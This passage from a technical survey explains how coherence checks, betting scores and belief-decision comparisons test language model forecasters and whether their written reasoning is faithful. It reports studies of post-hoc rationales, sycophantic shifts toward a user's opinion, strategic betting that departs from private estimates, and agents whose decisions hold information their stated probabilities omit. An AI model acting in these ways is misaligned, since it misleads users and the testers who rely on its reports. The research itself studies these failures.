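| One-directional quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on Bayes's theorem, which Fluri and colleagues take as a hint that complicated checks will keep finding failures in stronger models. They may be right, but the scores for different checks aren't comparable. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2.

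Random variation between runs explained only a small part of the failures. The researchers used the median of several runs for each forecast. When they asked the models the same question four times, the variation in answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

The researchers also tried to reduce these inconsistencies by prompting. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes failures from 58.8% to 68.6%, although the researchers don't regard the Bayes change as significant. Telling the model to restate each question in a standard form before answering didn't clearly improve results, even on paraphrases. Prompting can evidently help a model pass one check without making it more coherent in general.

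### Ten checks and two scores

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process and added a comparison with actual outcomes, which the earlier study lacked. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, plus 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the events fell between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

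GPT-4o then turned these base questions into linked sets. For example, it combined a question about a US law with one about a Canadian policy to write a third about whether both would happen by the same date. Most pairs of questions make odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets whose logic was wrong, because a badly worded negation can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. The researchers then asked the forecaster each question in a set separately.

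To compare different checks on one scale, they used a betting score of their own. The arbitrage profit in the previous section assumed fixed prices and a cap on the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine an automated market maker who adjusts each price as the trader buys or sells. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader chooses the new prices that make the smallest total gain, over all logically possible outcomes, as large as it can be. For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, that guaranteed gain is

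market-maker profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The bank forecasts of 0.6 for a cut and 0.5 for no cut score 0.0102, just over the researchers' failure threshold of 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the complement rule by 0.10, but they score 0.057 because logarithmic scoring gives the same gap more weight near 0 or 1.

Conditional questions work in the same way, except that one of the bets may be called off. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to an interest rate cut, 0.4 to a stock market rally given a cut, and 0.4 to getting both, instead of the required 0.28. The trader's best response is to move the three prices to 0.724, 0.466 and 0.337, which are coherent because the first two multiply to the third. If the bank doesn't cut, the conditional bet is void. The trader then loses 0.083 on the first price and gains 0.099 on the third, a net gain of 0.016. The gains and losses also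 come to 0.016 if the bank cuts and the market rallies, and if it cuts and the market doesn't. The general formula for this check gives the same result directly:

−2 ln(√(0.28 × 0.4) + √(0.72 × 0.6)) = 0.016.

The second score, which the researchers call frequentist, compares the miss with the amount of chance error one might excuse. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurred. Such a forecaster will be slightly incoherent by luck alone. If a, b and c are the stated probabilities of the cut, of the rally given a cut, and of both, the score is

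v = |ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. For the example this is 0.12 / 0.626 = 0.19. With n = 400, a miss of 2.58 standard deviations corresponds to a score of 0.129, which the researchers chose as the threshold, so these forecasts fail here too. The 400 is a convention, and Paleka and colleagues say that it doesn't estimate how much any real model's answers vary. Passing or failing this test is therefore no substitute for measuring a model's own noise floor.

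### Incoherence and forecasting error

The researchers tested eight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning. They correlated each forecaster's incoherence with its *Brier score*, the average squared distance between its forecasts and the outcomes. A positive correlation means the less coherent forecasters predicted worse. The table gives the correlations for the market-maker profit, along with how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed each check. Each cell gives the result for forecasting-site questions first and news questions second.

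| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57, 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51, 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68, 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14, −0.24 | 48%, 48% |
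| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.02 | 65%, 57% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.63 | 60%, 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78, 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20, −0.11 | 47%, 45% |

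The two conditional checks best predicted accuracy in both sets of questions. Doing better on the negation check, the simplest and most popular, was associated with higher accuracy in one set and lower accuracy in the other. This may be partly because a forecaster can easily pass it without knowing anything. The researchers point out that answering 0.5 to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. It fails the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

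These correlations come from a list of only 15 forecasters, minus any that predicted worse than a constant 0.5. General ability also explains some of the pattern, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The market-maker profits for all ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the combined frequentist scores reached 0.85 and 0.66.

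### Correcting the incoherence

If incoherent forecasts tend to be less accurate, removing the incoherence might improve them. Predd and colleagues' accuracy theorem gives another reason to expect this. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster to test the idea. Given a question, their program writes one or more linked questions, gets GPT-4o-mini's probability for each, finds the trader's coherent prices, and returns the new price for the original question. The program can also repeat the procedure on its corrected forecasts.

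Without any correction, GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.185 on the news questions. After four rounds of correction, the scores were:

- 0.201 with negations
- 0.175 with paraphrases
- 0.202 with both
- 0.173 with four expected-evidence questions, applied one after another

Lower is better, so two of the corrections helped a little and two did harm. The negation correction did improve the check it targeted, reducing the average negation profit from 0.036 to 0.004, but the average profit on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Fluri and colleagues had found the same pattern with prompts.

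This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the total penalty for the whole set. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a cut and 0.5 to no cut, and we move both to the midpoint, 0.6 and 0.4. If the bank cuts, the total squared penalty falls from 0.34 to 0.32. But the program returns only the forecast for the original question, and the penalty on that forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16 because it has moved toward the less accurate forecast. If GPT-4o-mini answers negated questions less well than ordinary ones, correcting with negations will tend to make its answers worse, which is probably part of what happened.

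### Bets on stock returns

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar ran a more exhaustive test, using the linear program from the previous section instead of separate rules. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each one, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and withheld the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall within each of the 14 possible sets of one, two or three ranges.

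The model answered each question in a new session with no access to the others. This is an extreme version of the spaced arrangement in the student experiments, because the model cannot remember any of its earlier answers. The researchers chose this setup to mimic real use, where different people ask related questions without knowing about each other. They collected 365,100 answers across all variations.

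GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released just before the sample period, was the most coherent of the 15 models. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, so its answers could typically be made coherent without changing any probability by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 for six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, so making its answers coherent meant changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

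Profits differed by a factor of nearly 100 across models, while Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had reliably different profits, but only 32 had reliably different Brier scores. A tester who wants to rank models can therefore learn more from their coherence than from the same number of outcomes, at least on questions like these, where much of the error is due to unavoidable chance.

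There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.91. First, several of the models finished training after the dates in the sample, and Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorised the returns would be perfectly coherent as well as unusually accurate. Second, some of the agreement is arithmetical, because incoherence itself raises the Brier score. Moving Mistral's answers to the nearest coherent set would lower their total squared penalty by at least 0.04 per stock-day, or about 0.003 for each of the 14 questions. The best and worst models' Brier scores differ by only 0.019.

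### More links, more incoherence

The researchers then asked about combinations of outcomes. Showing a model the returns of two stocks made its answers about either one less coherent, even before any question covered both. Adding the 16 questions about the two stocks' joint outcomes raised the profit by a further 0.0024. The researchers also tested combinations for one stock over up to four days, with up to 256 possible outcomes, and questions that connected different days again raised the profit.

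Part of this increase is automatic, since adding questions to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Each contained four questions about one stock alone and four about combinations with the other stock. In the "linked" sets, but not the "dispersed" ones, the four combinations added up to one of the single-stock events, which created an extra equation for the answers to satisfy. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets with two stocks and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison with two days. Models that look coherent on simple questions may therefore be less coherent on a set whose answers constrain each other in several ways.

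### Irrelevant notes and other changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar tested how much the wording of a request mattered by inserting a short note before the question they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the seven notes they tried increased the incoherence significantly, including one that mentioned the requester had drunk coffee that morning and one that mentioned a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from notes in which the requester felt "really optimistic about this" or knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Some notes raised the profit about tenfold.

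An optimistic investor may know something, so the note could legitimately change the forecast. But good news that raises the chance of a gain has to lower the chance of a loss by the same amount. If the note instead pulls every answer toward 70% and so raises both, the forecasts become incoherent.

Relevant information didn't always help either. The profit fell when the prompt listed how many of the 60 returns were in each range, but rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count them itself and start from the resulting shares. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a good deal more.

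GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs of a given prompt 95% of the time, so averaging the runs removed only a little of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness was not the main cause. Detecting this persistent incoherence requires changing the question or prompt.

Putting all 14 questions into one request, on the other hand, reduced the profit almost to zero, with what remained about the size of rounding error. Pairing each event with its complement also helped, while pairing events that had little to do with each other made things worse. The model could evidently make the numbers fit when it saw them together, much as the students could when their questions came in a row. Its incoherence in separate sessions doesn't mean that it lacks the arithmetic. (The same ability would let a model pass a badly designed test, which is the subject of a later section.)

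These prompt experiments tested one model on one kind of question, and other models might react differently. The method extends easily to questions that nobody can grade yet. When asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B had average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077.

### From error to unfaithful reasoning

These studies support using coherence checks to identify forecasters who tend to be less accurate and to detect when a model's answers depend on wording or details that should make no difference. None of the studies measured whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. Andrews and Sarkar asked only for a number. Fluri and colleagues had their models reason in writing before every forecast, and Paleka and colleagues did so for about half of their forecasters, but both teams scored only the final probabilities.

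Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency tests could one day help detect dishonest answers, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. The student experiments partly support that assumption, since people who knew the answer stayed coherent without effort. But people who always answered 0.5 were just as coherent, and so were those who were confidently wrong. A model that invents an argument for its answer also need not be lying about the probability, since it may report the same number it would have given without the argument.

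Incoherence goes with error, and error goes with unfaithful reasoning, but these links are of little help in flagging one suspicious chain of thought. The evidence for the first link comes from comparisons between whole models, whereas a tester needs to know which answers from the same model are wrong. Even a strong link between failed checks and wrong answers within one model would not add much. Suppose a failed check raised the chance that an answer was wrong from a third to a half. Shen and colleagues' experts found unfaithful reasoning for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. At those rates, and with no other connection between incoherence and faithfulness, the failed check would raise the probability of unfaithful reasoning only from about 33% to 38%.

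## Checking a final probability against its parts and against choices

If a model's written argument breaks a question into parts and gives a probability for each, a tester can compare the model's final probability with the one the parts imply. If the two differ, the written argument can't be a full account of how the model reached its final probability.

Suppose a model reasons that the central bank's decision depends on the next jobs report. It gives a weak report a probability of 0.3, a cut after a weak report 0.9, and a cut after any other report 0.2. If X is the cut and z is the weak report, the law of total probability requires

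P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If the model answers 0.60 when we ask about the cut directly, the residual is 0.19. We can also measure the residual in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a step from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The direct answer has log-odds of 0.405 and the implied answer has log-odds of −0.364, so the residual is about 0.77.

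A tester can ask for the parts in separate questions or take them from the model's written reasoning. Separate questions are easy to automate, but the model may never have considered those parts when it answered directly. Numbers from the written reasoning are better evidence about faithfulness, but many transcripts don't contain enough of them.

### Asking for the parts separately

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used separate questions to test seven models. Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check relies on the same law, but Potash's models also had to infer the hidden fact z from records in the prompt. There were four families of questions:

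- *Source* questions give reports on a claim from up to three sources, along with each source's track record. The hidden fact is whether a particular source is careful or careless.
- *Diagnostic* questions give an inspection log for a machine, and the hidden fact is which of three faults it has.
- *Causal* questions give a table of counts, such as how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. The hidden fact is something that affected both the charging method and the result, such as the production line.
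- *HoVer* questions take their name from a collection of claims that each combine several facts. Potash replaced the real names with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and added reports on each fact from sources of varying reliability. The hidden fact is either one of the combined facts or a source's reliability.

Every family except the causal one had two versions, one that stated every probability and one that used verbal descriptions such as "usually". Potash could calculate the correct answer to every question from the numbers used to generate it, and so could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

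One source question asks whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper that reports on the plant has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the correct probability of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities, and for the chance that the newspaper was careless, in a separate call. Potash raised answers below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered answers above 0.99 to 0.99 before taking log-odds, because 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds.

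### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual can come from answers that vary with the wording or from judgments that disagree under every wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three ways ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that..."). The residual for question i in wording k is then

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the part that persists and eᵢₖ is noise. Two estimates follow:

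- noise² = the average over questions of the variance of r across the three wordings
- persistent² = the average over questions of (the mean of the three residuals)² − noise²/3

The mean of three residuals still contains a third of the noise variance, so the second formula subtracts that amount. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose one model has residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every question, while another has 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. The average size of the residuals is 0.4 for both models. The formulas give a noise of 0.10 and a persistent residual of 0.40 for the first model, and a noise of 0.56 and a persistent residual of zero for the second, because its residuals cancel out.

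The table gives Potash's results in log-odds. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval for the persistent residual excludes zero. The correlation is between the size of a question's residual and the error in its direct answer.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Correlation with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.62 | 400 |
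| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.40 | 1,100 |

On the ordinary probability scale, the mean residuals run from 1.5 percentage points for GPT to 6.1 for Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual but seem to have different problems, since averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave most of Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions and consistently incoherent on a few. Its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual because the formula squares the residuals, which gives large ones more weight.

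The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they come from only 83 sets of linked questions. Opus's interval reaches 0.14, so its score of zero doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the noise includes random variation between runs as well as the effect of wording.

On the source and diagnostic questions that stated every probability, models only had to calculate, and no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Mean residuals were largest on the verbal HoVer questions, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models averaged only 0.075 and 0.110 on the verbal diagnostic questions, so translating words into numbers can't explain all of the incoherence. The direct answer differed from the value implied by the parts mainly when a model had to form its own numbers and also combine several connected facts.

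### Large residuals and wrong answers

Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are more useful to a tester than the earlier comparisons between whole models because they compare different answers from the same model. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1.

Part of this link is arithmetic. The residual is the distance between the direct answer and the implied one, so it can't be larger than the sum of their errors. If the residual is 0.77, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by 0.385 or more. Two estimates with unrelated, normally distributed errors of the same typical size would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 from this alone, and Haiku's 0.40 is barely higher. The direct answer and the parts can also share a mistake. Even when the residual was at most 0.1, the average error ranged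 from 0.21 to 0.41.

Models differed in whether the direct or the implied answer was less accurate. Among answers with residuals above 0.5, Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for its implied answers. Grok's direct answers were also slightly worse, at 1.15 against 1.03. The implied answers were worse for Haiku, at 1.41 against 0.89, and for DeepSeek, at 1.09 against 0.75, mostly because DeepSeek misjudged the hidden fact. GLM's two answers were about equally wrong, and GPT and Opus had too few large residuals to tell. Replacing every direct answer with the one its parts imply would therefore make some models more accurate and others less accurate.

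The amount of reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. GPT and Opus were the most coherent and reasoned the least, but models from different developers differ in many other ways. Within a single model, hard questions may produce both long reasoning and large residuals. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question and found correlations between reasoning length and residual size of −0.08 to 0.13, none distinguishable from zero. If a model reached its direct answer by reasoning through the parts, one might expect longer reasoning to bring that answer closer to the one the parts imply. But the shortest reasoning may already have been long enough, and Potash measured only the length of the reasoning, not its content.

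A model can therefore reason faithfully and still produce these residuals. It might estimate the chance of the plant closing by weighing the three reports as a whole, describe this accurately, and never consider whether the newspaper is careful. Its direct answer could then easily disagree with the parts it gives later.

### Numbers within one transcript

The tester can avoid this problem by using only the numbers in the model's argument. Suppose the model writes that central banks in this position have cut rates 40% of the time, that weak hiring doubles the odds, and that the governors' cautious speeches reduce them by a quarter. The base rate of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Doubling those odds and then reducing the result by a quarter gives even odds, or a probability of 0.50, but the model's final answer is 0.60.

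One possible cause is an *arithmetic slip*, which is compatible with faithful reasoning. Applying the same adjustments to the probability instead of the odds gives 0.40 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.60. Another is an *unstated adjustment*, in which something the model didn't mention, such as market prices, raised the odds by half. The argument may also be *post-hoc reasoning*, in which the model settled on 0.60 before writing it and the base rate and adjustments didn't affect the answer.

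All three produce the same transcript, so we can't tell them apart by reading it more carefully, but we might by changing the base rate. Suppose we edit it from 40% to 20% and let the model finish from there. Correct arithmetic would give 0.27. A model that repeats the slip would answer 0.30, one that makes the same unstated adjustment would answer 0.36, and one that had already chosen its number would stay near 0.60. In practice we would need many runs to tell 0.30 from 0.36, and a model might notice the edit and correct it.

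Sometimes the value of a wrong answer shows what mistake the model made. In one of Potash's causal questions, a laboratory had tested 300 batteries, and DeepSeek had to say what share would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. The parts it gave in other calls implied 0.605, which was correct, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is 132/196, the share among batteries that were actually charged slowly, most of which came from the more reliable production line. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models answered the wrong question, which explains their numbers without assuming that they chose them in advance.

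This check is hard to run on a large scale because models often leave out the numbers. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared debating models' private reasoning with the confidence they expressed across 480 assessments. Only 40% to 50% of the private reasoning contained an explicit estimate. When it did, the estimate did not match the expressed confidence in 17.6% of cases when a model debated a copy of itself, and in 20.4% when the models made public bets. In some of these cases, the model wrote that it was betting strategically and not according to its real confidence. Such a mismatch isn't a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because the model openly stated the reason for it.

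### Scoring how well the argument supports the number

A second model can also judge whether the reasoning supports the forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* for Prophet Arena, which tests models on live prediction-market questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how well the reasoning led to the final probabilities. A 5 required every probability to be "mathematically derivable" from the evidence and its weights. A 3 meant some numbers seemed loosely connected to the evidence, and a 1 meant they were arbitrary.

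On this criterion, the average score was 3.97 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, 3.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.48 for Grok 4 and 2.59 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 2.14. People who graded 170 examples without seeing the judge's marks differed from those marks by 0.37 of a point on average, so the judge seems to be a reasonable substitute for a human reader.

But neither shows whether the argument produced the number. A model that picks a forecast first and then writes a careful derivation would get a higher grade than one that makes an unstated adjustment but describes the rest of its reasoning honestly.

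Some of this reasoning seems to have presented the forecast rather than produced it. Yang and colleagues used a special prompt to get the detailed reasoning that the judge graded. No model's Brier score differed significantly between this prompt and the usual one, which asked for a three-sentence rationale. They concluded that the special prompt mainly produced a structured summary and did not improve the forecasting. Individual forecasts could still have changed, if some became more accurate and others less.

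The models also received current market prices, and their forecasts generally stayed close to those prices. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave about 74% to Madrid, 15% to a draw and 14% to Al Hilal. GPT-4o answered 70%, 20% and 10%. It wrote that it had adjusted the probabilities slightly because Madrid's line-up problems and new coach made a draw more likely. The draw probability moved in the direction the argument implies, but the argument would have supported 17% or 25% just as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the same problems, judged them less important, and gave Madrid 79%. We can check such an argument for contradictions but can't calculate a residual from it.

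Yang and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to 1, and nearly all did. However, the models gave all the probabilities for an event in one answer, so they could make the numbers fit as they wrote. Longer lists don't always sum correctly, even when written this way. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models estimated each of 48 teams' chances of reaching the World Cup semifinals. Four teams reach that stage, so each list should have summed to four, but several of the 28 lists did not.

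Two parts of an answer can also seem to conflict when they don't. Schröder and colleagues asked for the most likely scoreline of each match and for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The scoreline often implied a different result from the one with the highest probability. This can be coherent, because 1–1 could be the most likely score at 12% while a home win has a total probability of 45% divided among 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and other scores.

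The model's scoreline and probabilities agreed more often when it gave the scoreline first. Without web search, they agreed in 69.0% of forecasts with the scoreline first and 62.4% with the probabilities first. With web search, the figures were 83.8% and 79.7%. A tester who treated every disagreement as a sign of unfaithfulness would therefore get different results depending on the order, even though the order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the probabilities.

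### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

A model's stated probability should also fit its choices. Suppose a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the average result should accept the bet when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). For a bet that wins two points, that threshold is 33.3%, so if a model gives the event a 60% probability but refuses the bet, its choice doesn't seem to be based on the probability it stated.

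Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings. The models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, judged who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicted the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, the researchers asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, all separately. They presented equivalent decisions in three ways:

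- as an instruction to act above a given probability
- as a choice in which missing a real case costs a given number of times as much as a false alarm
- as a bet with given winnings and losses

They then checked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all of its answers. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the other answers. The weakest models' stated probabilities predicted what they would do much less well.

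Weaker models also changed their decisions depending on how a choice was presented. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when it was described differently. This effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers examined. Smolin and Wilder think the weaker models can still have something like degrees of belief, but don't reliably convert them into numbers and then apply the stated rule.

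Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions without assuming how the model values different outcomes. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease. If 40% of those it decides to treat turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. They also require that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift toward actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

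In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information beyond their stated probabilities, though not much for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues describe this as an agent that knows more than it says. A less suspicious explanation is that the stated probability is imprecise. If a model rounds 34% down to 30% but acts on the unrounded number, or if its answers vary at random between sessions, the decision will add information even though the model is hiding nothing.

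### Other explanations for a mismatch

Risk attitude is the most familiar alternative. Suppose a model states a probability of 40% and refuses a bet that wins two points or loses one. At 40%, the bet gains an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. But if the model weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains, the bet is worth taking only when the probability is above 50%, so refusing it is consistent with the stated 40%. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could make the higher thresholds for bets rational.

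Instructions can have the same effect. A medical assistant told to be cautious may recommend a test for a disease it considers unlikely, and a model trained to discourage gambling may refuse every bet. A model playing a confident debater may also bet more than its private estimate justifies. As Andrews recommended for tests of preferences, a tester should at least keep the role the same.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the uncertainty about preferences by telling the model what each outcome is worth, although the model may still fail to follow those values. It also uses tasks with known correct probabilities, so the tester can tell a wrong probability from a bad decision. A simpler precaution is to offer the same bet on different events. Risk aversion can explain why a model refuses a bet on an event it rates at 60%, but not why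 it then accepts the identical bet on one it rates at 40%.

Some mismatches are hard to explain by preferences. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a maze to collect a key and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the wall blocked that direction. The model evidently had the information but did not use it. They also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations, instead of from stated probabilities, and found that its moves fitted those beliefs better after it had reasoned. When they interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice, they found that the preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through.

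Even a real conflict between a stated probability and a choice would not show that the model fabricated its argument for the probability. The argument could accurately explain the probability while something else determined the choice. For the choice to test the argument, both answers must follow from the same reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They generated five pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The reasoning text therefore affected the probability, though not necessarily through the reasons it gave. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. Comparing a probability from one session with a choice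 from another can therefore make a model look inconsistent when its reasoning reached a different conclusion in each session.

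## Checks on how a probability changes with evidence and reasoning

The checks so far compare probabilities that a model gives on fixed information. Probability theory also constrains how a probability should change when new information arrives. Suppose a model gives an interest rate cut a probability of 0.6. It also gives a weak jobs report a probability of 0.5 if the bank is going to cut and 0.2 if it isn't. We then add a weak jobs report to the prompt and ask about the cut again. Bayes's theorem fixes the answer:

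P(cut given weak report) = 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.38 = 0.79.

The 0.6 is the model's *prior*, the 0.5 and 0.2 are its *likelihoods*, and the revised probability is its *posterior*. If the model answers 0.90, the residual is 0.11. The check tests only whether the posterior fits the prior and likelihoods, which may all be wrong about the economy.

A trader can exploit this kind of failure too, using a Dutch book devised by the philosopher David Lewis, if the trader knows that the model will jump to 0.90 after a weak report. Before the report, the trader buys a contract on the cut at 0.79, void unless the report is weak, and sells 0.11 of a contract on a weak report at the model's price of 0.38. If the report is weak, the trader sells a contract on the cut at the new price of 0.90. This gains 0.11 on the cut and loses 0.07 on the report, for a net gain of 0.04. If the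 report isn't weak, the first contract is void and the trader keeps the 0.04 received for the second.

The trader has to know in advance how the model will react. This is hard with a person, but a tester can easily show a language model an invented report and see how it answers. The tester can also keep the rest of the prompt the same, whereas people usually learn other things in the meantime.

### Evidence and the user's opinion

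*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used Bayes's theorem to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Models predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether actions would be acceptable in a given country. For each case, the researchers asked for a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior. They asked for the posterior with the evidence alone, with the evidence plus a named person's belief that the outcome would occur, and with the evidence plus the same belief from the user. The named person's belief served as a control, because an opinion can itself be evidence.

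Even with no opinion in the prompt, the six models' posteriors typically differed from the calculated ones by 0.20 to 0.45. Attributing the belief to the user instead of a named person raised the log-odds by a further 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would move a probability of 0.50 to about 0.52 and 0.76, respectively.

The user's opinion didn't always make the models less Bayesian. When a model had already moved too far on the evidence, agreeing with the user increased its error, and when it had not moved far enough, agreeing usually reduced the error. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the comparison covers cases where the opinion pushed the posterior up, and raising a number that is already too high can only make it worse. But the reduction in error can hide unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the weak jobs report moves our model only from 0.60 to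 0.68, short of 0.79. The user then says they expect a cut, and the model answers 0.78 with an argument that mentions only the jobs report. The residual has fallen from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the argument omits the user's opinion, which moved the number. Atwell and colleagues describe such cases as being right for the wrong reason.

The calculated posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave sensible weight to a well-informed user would look irrational on this measure.

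### Reasoning, code and an invented simulation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on linked questions about future events, asked in separate chats and then in one chat. It used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three probability rules. With separate chats, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. With one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario allowed a Dutch book for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar had seen the same pattern with stock returns. A test of updating is therefore easier to pass when the prior and the evidence are in the same chat.

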